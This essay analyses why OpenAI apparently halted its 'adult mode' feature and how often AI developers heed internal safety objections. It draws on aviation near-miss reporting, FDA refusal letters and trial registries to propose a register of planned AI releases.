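| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
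|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

The last column assumes that the researcher would have found the evidence if it existed. Outsiders can't search OpenAI's files, so the lack of a public email giving the reason for the hold is even weaker evidence than the smoking-gun row suggests.

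### Applying the tests to adult mode

All four explanations pass their hoop tests, so the tests rule none of them out. Advisers and staff objected before the hold, and OpenAI knew of the advisers' objection because they raised it in a briefing with the company. Investors reportedly complained. OpenAI said in March that it was continuing to improve the accuracy of its age check, so the check still needed work. The company had also begun to concentrate on its core product in December, and it cut other projects in the same week as adult mode.

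The advisers' opposition was unanimous and vividly worded, but it is weaker evidence for the objection explanation than it looks, because a council on well-being might well have opposed AI erotica whatever later happened to the product. OpenAI also kept working on the feature for at least a month after the briefing. Even after the March delay, a spokesperson told the Journal what the coming release would and would not produce. If the advisers' arguments alone had been enough, OpenAI would probably have stopped in January. The former employee's departure is also evidence against the objection explanation, because people seldom leave over a plan they expect to defeat.

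However, Engadget's account of the Financial Times report says the earlier delays came while OpenAI was debating whether to release the feature at all. If so, the objections may have been having an effect privately while the company talked publicly about priorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also mentions internal discussions about scrapping the project. Neither account says when the discussions began or who wanted to scrap the project, so this evidence is weak.

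OpenAI's promise to research emotional attachment also suggests that safety concerns played a part in the decision. Its advisers had warned about attachment, and a company that was only cutting costs would have no need to study it. Technical trouble alone doesn't explain the promise well either, because the research would not fix the age check or the training data. But the promise was easy to make, and it sounded more responsible than a remark about side quests.

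Publicity may also have persuaded OpenAI, or its investors, when the same arguments in a private briefing had not. Early in March the company still intended to launch, but by 26 March it had no plans to. The advisers had made their case weeks before this period, and the Journal published their warnings during it. If publicity made the difference, it would be misleading to say that OpenAI listened to its advisers, although their warnings would still have helped to stop the launch.

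The strongest public evidence that internal objections helped stop the launch is The Decoder's report that OpenAI gave internal concerns as one reason for the March delay. A recording or full text of OpenAI's statement would greatly strengthen this claim, though "internal concerns" could still include worries about revenue. The unnamed sources behind the later reports are no substitute for that statement, because any who had fought the feature would have reason to present its end as their victory. None of the public evidence both confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

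### An update with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule can combine evidence of this kind. The researcher multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that exactly one of the four explanations was the main reason for the hold, and that each starts at 25%. Suppose also that the chance of unanimous opposition from the advisers was 0.8 if objections were the main reason and 0.4 otherwise. Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for objections and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 for each of the other three. These add up to 0.50, so the probability that objections were the main reason rises to 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%.

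The table extends the calculation to two more pieces of evidence. Each number in brackets is the assumed probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation is correct.

| Main reason | Start | After the advisers' opposition | After work continued | After Sora closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | 25% | 40% (0.8) | 31% (0.4) | 20% (0.2) |
| Investors' concern | 25% | 20% (0.4) | 23% (0.6) | 22% (0.3) |
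| Technical trouble | 25% | 20% (0.4) | 23% (0.6) | 15% (0.2) |
| Return to core products | 25% | 20% (0.4) | 23% (0.6) | 44% (0.6) |

The advisers' opposition raises the probability that objections stopped the launch by 15 percentage points, and the continued work lowers it by nine. A researcher who stopped reading in January would have been much more confident in that explanation than one who followed the project into March.

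Sora's closure then makes strategy a much more likely explanation. A company clearing away side projects would probably drop several at about the same time. Sora, a video app, closed two days before adult mode was stopped, which would be something of a coincidence if objections to erotica were the main reason. Investors' concern remains almost as plausible as before, because investors who wanted a more focused company could have pressed for both decisions. The cuts to Instant Checkout belong to the same change of direction, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case for strategy.

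Researchers who agree on every fact could still rank the explanations differently, because this last step depends heavily on how much more likely they think the Sora closure was if strategy was the main reason. OpenAI had been narrowing its focus since December, so it might have closed Sora that week whatever was happening to adult mode. If the chance of the closure was 0.5 with strategy as the main reason and 0.4 under each of the other explanations, the final probabilities would be 29% for objections and 27% for strategy.

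### When it takes several reasons to stop a launch

The calculation assumed that the launch was stopped for one main reason, which is probably wrong. The Next Web describes the feature's technical, ethical and commercial problems as compounding one another. An objection may stop a launch only because the product is also expensive, late or unlikely to earn much.

In a hypothetical case, managers give a feature 10 points for expected growth, then subtract 4 for technical trouble, 3 for investors' doubts and 5 for the harms that staff and advisers have warned about. The total is −2, so they drop it.

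| What managers take into account | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three problems | −2 | Stopped |
| No warnings from staff and advisers | +3 | Launched |
| No technical trouble | +2 | Launched |
| No investors' doubts | +1 | Launched |

Three problems together stopped the launch, and it would have gone ahead if any one of them had been removed. The safety engineer who says her objection stopped it is right, and so is the finance director who says the investors did. There is no good way to say what percentage of the decision was due to safety, because each problem mattered only in the presence of the other two.

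If the technical trouble had subtracted 11 points instead of 4, the total would have been −9 with the warnings and −4 without them, so the managers would have dropped the feature either way. The staff would have raised the same concerns just as forcefully, and the managers might sincerely have mentioned them in the announcement, but the objection would not have changed the result.

It is therefore better to ask whether the launch would have gone ahead without the objection, with everything else unchanged, than to ask whether safety or business stopped it. If it would have, the objection belongs in the heeding rate, even if cost and delay were also necessary. This is hard to answer because the reasons are not separate in practice. Investors feared for OpenAI's reputation partly because they expected the feature to hurt people. The advisers had warned that minors would get in, which made errors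 in the age check more serious than errors in a tool for recommending films.

Safety measures can also stop a product by delaying it. OpenAI wanted to test its age prediction before launching adult mode. If it had relied on users' stated ages, it might have launched in December, before the March cuts. The wish to keep children out would then be one cause of the hold, even if the managers who made the final decision were thinking only about side quests. The hold would still not show that OpenAI heeded an objection, since Altman had promised an age limit from the start.

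### The document that would settle the case

The most useful document would be a record of the decision written by the managers who made it, between the delay in early March and the hold on 26 March, before reporters began to ask about it. It would need to show which options they considered and rejected, and why. A memo that only listed "safety, quality and focus" would not help much.

An internal record might show that engineers could have launched in May with an acceptable age check, that the budget was available, and that Altman or Simo turned the plan down because of the risk of emotional dependence. Such a record would be close to doubly decisive evidence that the objections stopped the launch. A list of priorities from early January, with adult mode already crossed out before the advisers met, would be strong evidence against that explanation. OpenAI may not have either document.

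OpenAI's next steps could provide weaker evidence. If it launches the feature as soon as the age check improves, without publishing any research on attachment, technical trouble will look like a more important reason for the hold than it does now. If it solves the technical problems and has money to spare but still waits for the research, the objections will look more important. Neither outcome would be conclusive, because the company's reasons for continuing a hold can differ from its reasons for starting one.

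Adult mode is unusually visible because Altman announced it before it was ready. Users were waiting for it, so reporters had a reason to ask about each missed date, and OpenAI had to give some answer. The subject also attracted attention that a cancelled invoice-sorting tool would not have. Because the public already knew of the product, what employees and advisers told journalists was easier to understand and publish.

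## How aviation and medicine record near misses and stopped projects

Aviation and drug regulation depend less on the kind of luck that made adult mode visible. American flight crews have a routine way to report events in which nobody got hurt, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes down its reasons when it refuses to approve a drug. Neither system was designed to record objections inside a company, but both have run into the problems that such a record would face.

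### How NASA collects reports from pilots

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told their own company, but airlines had no way to pass on such a warning. In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to provide a way to do so.

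Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report unsafe events or hazards to NASA, which cannot punish them. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, describes this as a buffer between people who report safety lapses and people who police aviation. The FAA pays for most of the work, but NASA pays for the director, which NASA (2016) says protects the reporting system's independence.

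According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to ASRS within ten days will not be fined or have her licence suspended, even if the FAA finds that she broke the rule. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, events that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix the problem. They group reports about the same event, choose some for fuller analysis, and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and the date, as proof of filing, and removes those details from its own records. Finally, it destroys the original report and adds an anonymised version to a public database.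 Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. It could not order Los Angeles airport to change its confusing markings, but after an alert about them that year, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway.

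Researchers cannot use the reports NASA receives to calculate how often anything happens, because nobody knows how many people saw a similar event and did not report it. The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but this does not mean that flying became 39% safer. Comparisons between places fail for the same reason. If crews report 50 of 100 dangerous events at one airport and 30 of 300 at another, the second airport looks safer even though it had three times as many dangerous events.

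The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to study distributions or trends, and recommends them for finding hazards that deserve further analysis. It says that nobody verifies most of them. It also says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have a similar weakness. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* found that people had reported roughly 0.01% to 44% of the side effects of statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, depending on the drug and the effect.

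AI has no widely adopted equivalent system for reporting near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Even a good copy of ASRS would probably miss most averted deployments, because the people who know about them would have little use for immunity. A pilot who has flown too close to another aircraft may have broken a rule, so immunity gives her a reason to report it. A captain who refuses to take off with a faulty instrument can report the fault, but she has broken no rule and doesn't need immunity. Likewise, the safety engineer who opposed the dosing assistant has no regulatory penalty to fear. She is bound by a confidentiality agreement, and immunity like the FAA's would not release her from it.

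### Why lucky escapes look like good decisions

Reports of near misses help only if people treat them as warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked business students, NASA staff and space industry contractors to judge Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Chris was short of time, so he skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw.

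Each participant read one of three endings, and Chris made the same decisions in all of them. In one, the spacecraft worked normally. In another, the flaw caused a problem soon after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the craft keep sending data. In the third, the same problem occurred with the sun in a different position, and the mission was lost. Participants judged Chris about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and less favorably after the loss.

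Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether a Mars rover should drive through a dust storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. People who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to let it drive than people without that history, though both groups knew the odds. With a 40% risk in each storm, a rover has a 22% chance of surviving three in a row (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so surviving a few storms is no reason to doubt the figure.

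The same habit affects judgements of doctors. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described five studies in which undergraduates rated other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated decisions of this kind more highly when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew they had all the relevant information the physician had. Those who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

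One reason may be that people who know an outcome pay more attention to the arguments that fit it. After a death, the 8% risk looks like an obvious warning, and after a recovery it looks like a small risk to take for five more years of life. It also takes more effort to imagine an event that did not happen than to notice a successful launch or a recovered patient.

One launch without harm is only very weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose a launch is equally likely to be risky, with a 10% chance of hurting someone, or sound, with a 1% chance. If nobody gets hurt, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the launch was risky from 50% to 48%. After ten such launches without harm, it would still be 28%. If someone does get hurt the first time, it rises to 91%.

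Baron and Hershey's studies of gambles come closer to an averted deployment. Students rated a choice more highly when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. Colleagues might likewise approve more of a manager who cancels a dangerous product if they could see the injuries it would have caused, but they cannot. The students were rating invented people, so the results are only suggestive about promotions and budgets in a real company. They do suggest that a record of release decisions should include what managers knew when they decided, before anyone could judge the decision by its result.

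### The refusals that drug regulators write down

A drug that the FDA refuses to approve resembles a stopped AI release more closely than an aviation near miss does. When the agency cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them. For most of the system's history, the FDA treated letters about unapproved drugs as confidential, so the public had to rely on what companies chose to announce.

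FDA researchers were able to compare the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015), a study in the medical journal *BMJ*, examined all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided the letters into 687 separate statements and looked for matches in the press releases.

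| What the FDA wrote | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 FDA letters, and 13 of the press releases they did issue matched nothing in the letter. In those 24 cases (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release. The reasons were rarely technicalities, since 29 letters cited problems with both safety and effectiveness and only 13% cited neither.

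Companies were much more open about the need for a new trial than about deaths. A new trial can delay a product by years, which investors would notice anyway, but a company can keep a higher death rate private. An AI developer that has cancelled a product can also choose what to disclose, and fewer outsiders are waiting for its explanation. The *BMJ* figures don't measure how often AI developers leave out safety reasons, but they show that companies in a closely regulated industry with attentive investors left out most of theirs.

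Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA would not review at all. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that companies had made public only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Yet CSPI, an American consumer group, says in *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA* that companies almost always announce that they have filed an application. Anyone who followed only these announcements would hear about many applications without learning how some of them ended.

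A company can also avoid a formal refusal by withdrawing first. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that Health Canada considered 272 new drug substances from December 2015 to the end of 2022 and did not approve 15 of them. Companies had withdrawn 13 of the 15, including 11 after officials found gaps in the data that would have prevented approval. Health Canada generally published little or nothing about those gaps. A register of AI releases that recorded only formal rejections would likewise let managers avoid an entry by dropping a plan before the safety review.

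### The FDA starts to publish its letters

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act on it. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also considered publishing them but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column by the campaigner Josh Morrison, quotes him explaining that the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential details, and "never industry objections".

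The FDA published its first large batch of complete response letters in July 2025. It contained more than 200 letters, all about drugs that the agency had later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). Most were already public in the files on individual drugs. Using this batch to study why drugs fail would have introduced survivorship bias, because it included only drugs that were eventually approved.

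In September 2025 the FDA filled part of the gap with its next batch, 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, removing trade secrets and personal details but leaving in the companies' names.

The FDA has not kept this promise consistently. In April 2026, a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to give companies a larger role in the process and to remove confidential information more fully, and the FDA stopped publishing. It confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), a trade news site. On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported another apparent pause. Marty Makary, the commissioner who began the policy,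 had asked Congress to write it into law but has since left. An AI register that depended on one official's support could stop just as easily.

The letters also miss most internal objections, because the FDA sends them only when it refuses an application. If a company's own toxicologist persuades it to drop a drug before it applies for approval, the FDA sends no letter.

### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

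Clinical-trial registration creates a record earlier, before the sponsor knows the result. The sponsor enters the trial in a public database, with its planned size and main measure of success. If the sponsor then publishes nothing, anyone can see that a result is missing. Before registration, researchers learned of most trials from published articles, so they could not count the trials whose results never appeared. Leading medical journals began to require registration as a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many trials.

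With a complete list of trials, researchers can find results that journals left out or misreported. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) searched journals for 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published as though the result were positive, and 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA considered only 38 of 74 (51%) positive.

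Reviewers now make this comparison routinely. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* describes how they search the FDA's reviews for studies missing from the literature. But those reviews cover approved drugs. Miller (2015) likewise audited disclosure for 15 drugs that the FDA had approved in 2012. Trial registries also cover drugs that companies later abandon, because sponsors register trials before anyone knows which drugs will succeed.

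A registry is much more useful for learning that something stopped than for learning why. In the main US registry, sponsors that end a trial early are asked for a brief reason, but they write it themselves and can put "business decision."

### What a register of planned AI releases would need

Some recent proposals would supply parts of an AI equivalent. Sidhu and colleagues offer monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template, and describe a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting of both incidents and near misses. Both start from an event involving an AI system, so they would normally exclude a product cancelled before anyone used it. The Carnegie Mellon slides go further and suggest listing systems before any incident occurs. A register of release decisions would combine such a list with a record of who objected and what happened next.

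The dosing assistant can illustrate how it might work.

| Moment | What the register would receive | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets a launch date | The type of product, its intended users and the planned date | Yearly totals for each type of product |
| The safety engineer objects | Her role, the date and a sentence about dangerous doses | Nothing yet |
| The chief executive cancels the launch | The outcome, the main reasons and what she knew when she decided | Yearly totals, then an anonymised entry after some years |

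The company would have to register the plan before deciding whether to release the product, because otherwise it could leave out launches it didn't want on record. Setting a launch date is a workable trigger for registration, though it would miss ideas that staff had talked managers out of earlier. If the company filed no outcome within a year of the planned date, the register's staff would ask for one, so that a launch that was postponed and then dropped would still be counted.

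ASRS can be voluntary because one report is enough to reveal a hazard. A register meant to produce rates has to include every plan, so registration would have to be compulsory, at least for products that could seriously hurt people. Journals could require trial registration because researchers want to publish. For AI, the requirement would probably have to come from a law, or from large buyers, such as hospitals and government departments, that refused to buy unregistered products.

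A body that neither regulates AI companies nor sells AI would take NASA's role. It should accept objections from employees as well as companies, since a company may forget an objection or prefer not to mention it. Having two sources would also let the body estimate how many objections went unreported. Suppose companies report 20 objections, employees report 30, and 15 appear in both sets. Employees have reported three quarters of the objections that companies reported. If they also reported three quarters of the others, there were 30 / 0.75, or 40, objections in total. The register would hold 35 and miss about five. The true total is probably higher, because an objection that is easy for one side to report tends to be easy for the other.

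This calculation requires the register's staff to recognise when two reports concern the same objection, so they could not destroy identifying details as early as NASA does, and employees would have to trust them with those details for longer. Employees would also need a law that let them report despite a confidentiality agreement and forbade retaliation. An engineer whose mistake had created the danger might also need immunity like that given to pilots.

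The totals would allow a comparison between plans that drew objections and plans that did not, which no existing source can support. Suppose companies register 3,000 plans and staff object to 240. Companies do not release 90 of those 240 (38%), or 690 of the other 2,760 (25%). If 25% of the plans with an objection would have stopped anyway, that accounts for 60 of the 90, so the objections stopped about 30 launches, a heeding rate of 12.5%. This estimate would be too high if staff object mostly to weak products that would have failed regardless, and too low if they object mostly to ambitious ones that managers badly wanted to launch.

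### Lawsuits, trivial entries and secrets

Written objections can become evidence in court, so lawyers may advise staff to stop writing them. A register could then leave companies with fewer records than they have now. The FDA's experience supports part of this worry. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that investors who sue may compare a company's statements with the published letter. The lawyer Eva Temkin argued in June 2026 that publication breaks the agency's own rules, according to RAPS's *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*. But the FDA writes the letters and does not stop because a company might get sued, so its experience is weak evidence about whether a company's own engineers would stop writing objections.

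Aviation safety reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, so many people will describe their own mistakes in writing if they trust that they are protected. As part of that protection, NASA destroys the original report. American medicine relies on legal privilege instead. Under a 2005 law on patient safety, hospitals can send analyses of errors to approved organisations, and courts generally cannot order anyone to hand those analyses over. Lawyers can still obtain the patient's medical record.

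A similar rule for AI could protect the register's entry but leave the company's emails and test results open to the courts. An injured patient could still obtain everything she could have obtained before the register existed. However, the rule would not make the engineer more willing to write candid emails, and neither aviation nor medicine shows whether she would write the entry but phone her manager about everything else.

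Companies might also fill the register with trivial cases. Company A in the earlier example heeded 85 of 170 objections. If it invented 100 minor objections to products it never meant to sell, and heeded them all, its rate would rise from 50% to 69%. NASA handles its many minor reports by having experts read every report and enter fewer than a fifth in the database. The FAA also acknowledges that some people may report mainly to reduce their own blame, though it considers this increasingly rare. But screening alone would not be enough for AI, because a company could gain a reputation for caution by inventing cases, while a pilot gains nothing by inventing a near miss. The register's operators could ask for proof of a real plan, such as a budget or test results, and audit a random sample. Publishing totals for the whole industry rather than a score for each company would remove most of the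 reward for padding.

The most difficult objection is that entries could reveal trade secrets or what a dangerous model can do. Fierce Biotech reports that the drug petition listed confidential details the FDA had failed to remove from published letters, including rejections of products from Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics. Gottlieb's remark about staff time suggests that careful redaction takes a lot of work even for a large agency.

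Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reports that Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues want deadlines for publishing the drug regulator's letters, clear redaction standards, and short neutral summaries of letters that redaction makes unreadable. Under their proposal, as in Europe, a company would have to justify each passage it wanted to hide, and the agency would make the final decision. The European regulator also usually publishes an account of applications that companies withdraw, which are the most similar to averted deployments.

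An AI register would initially contain much less sensitive information, because an entry of a few sentences could omit test prompts, model designs and instructions for causing harm. For the dosing assistant, "recommended dangerous doses in testing" would be enough. NASA was similarly cautious at first and removed aircraft makes and models from its public records until 1995.

Removing names works less well for the most powerful AI models than for flights, because thousands of flights resemble one another and only a handful of companies build those models. If the register reported that a company had withheld a model that year because of its biological capabilities, rivals could probably guess which company, and attackers would learn whose files were worth stealing. Entries about such models might have to stay confidential for many years, while those about medical assistants and recruitment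 tools could appear much sooner.
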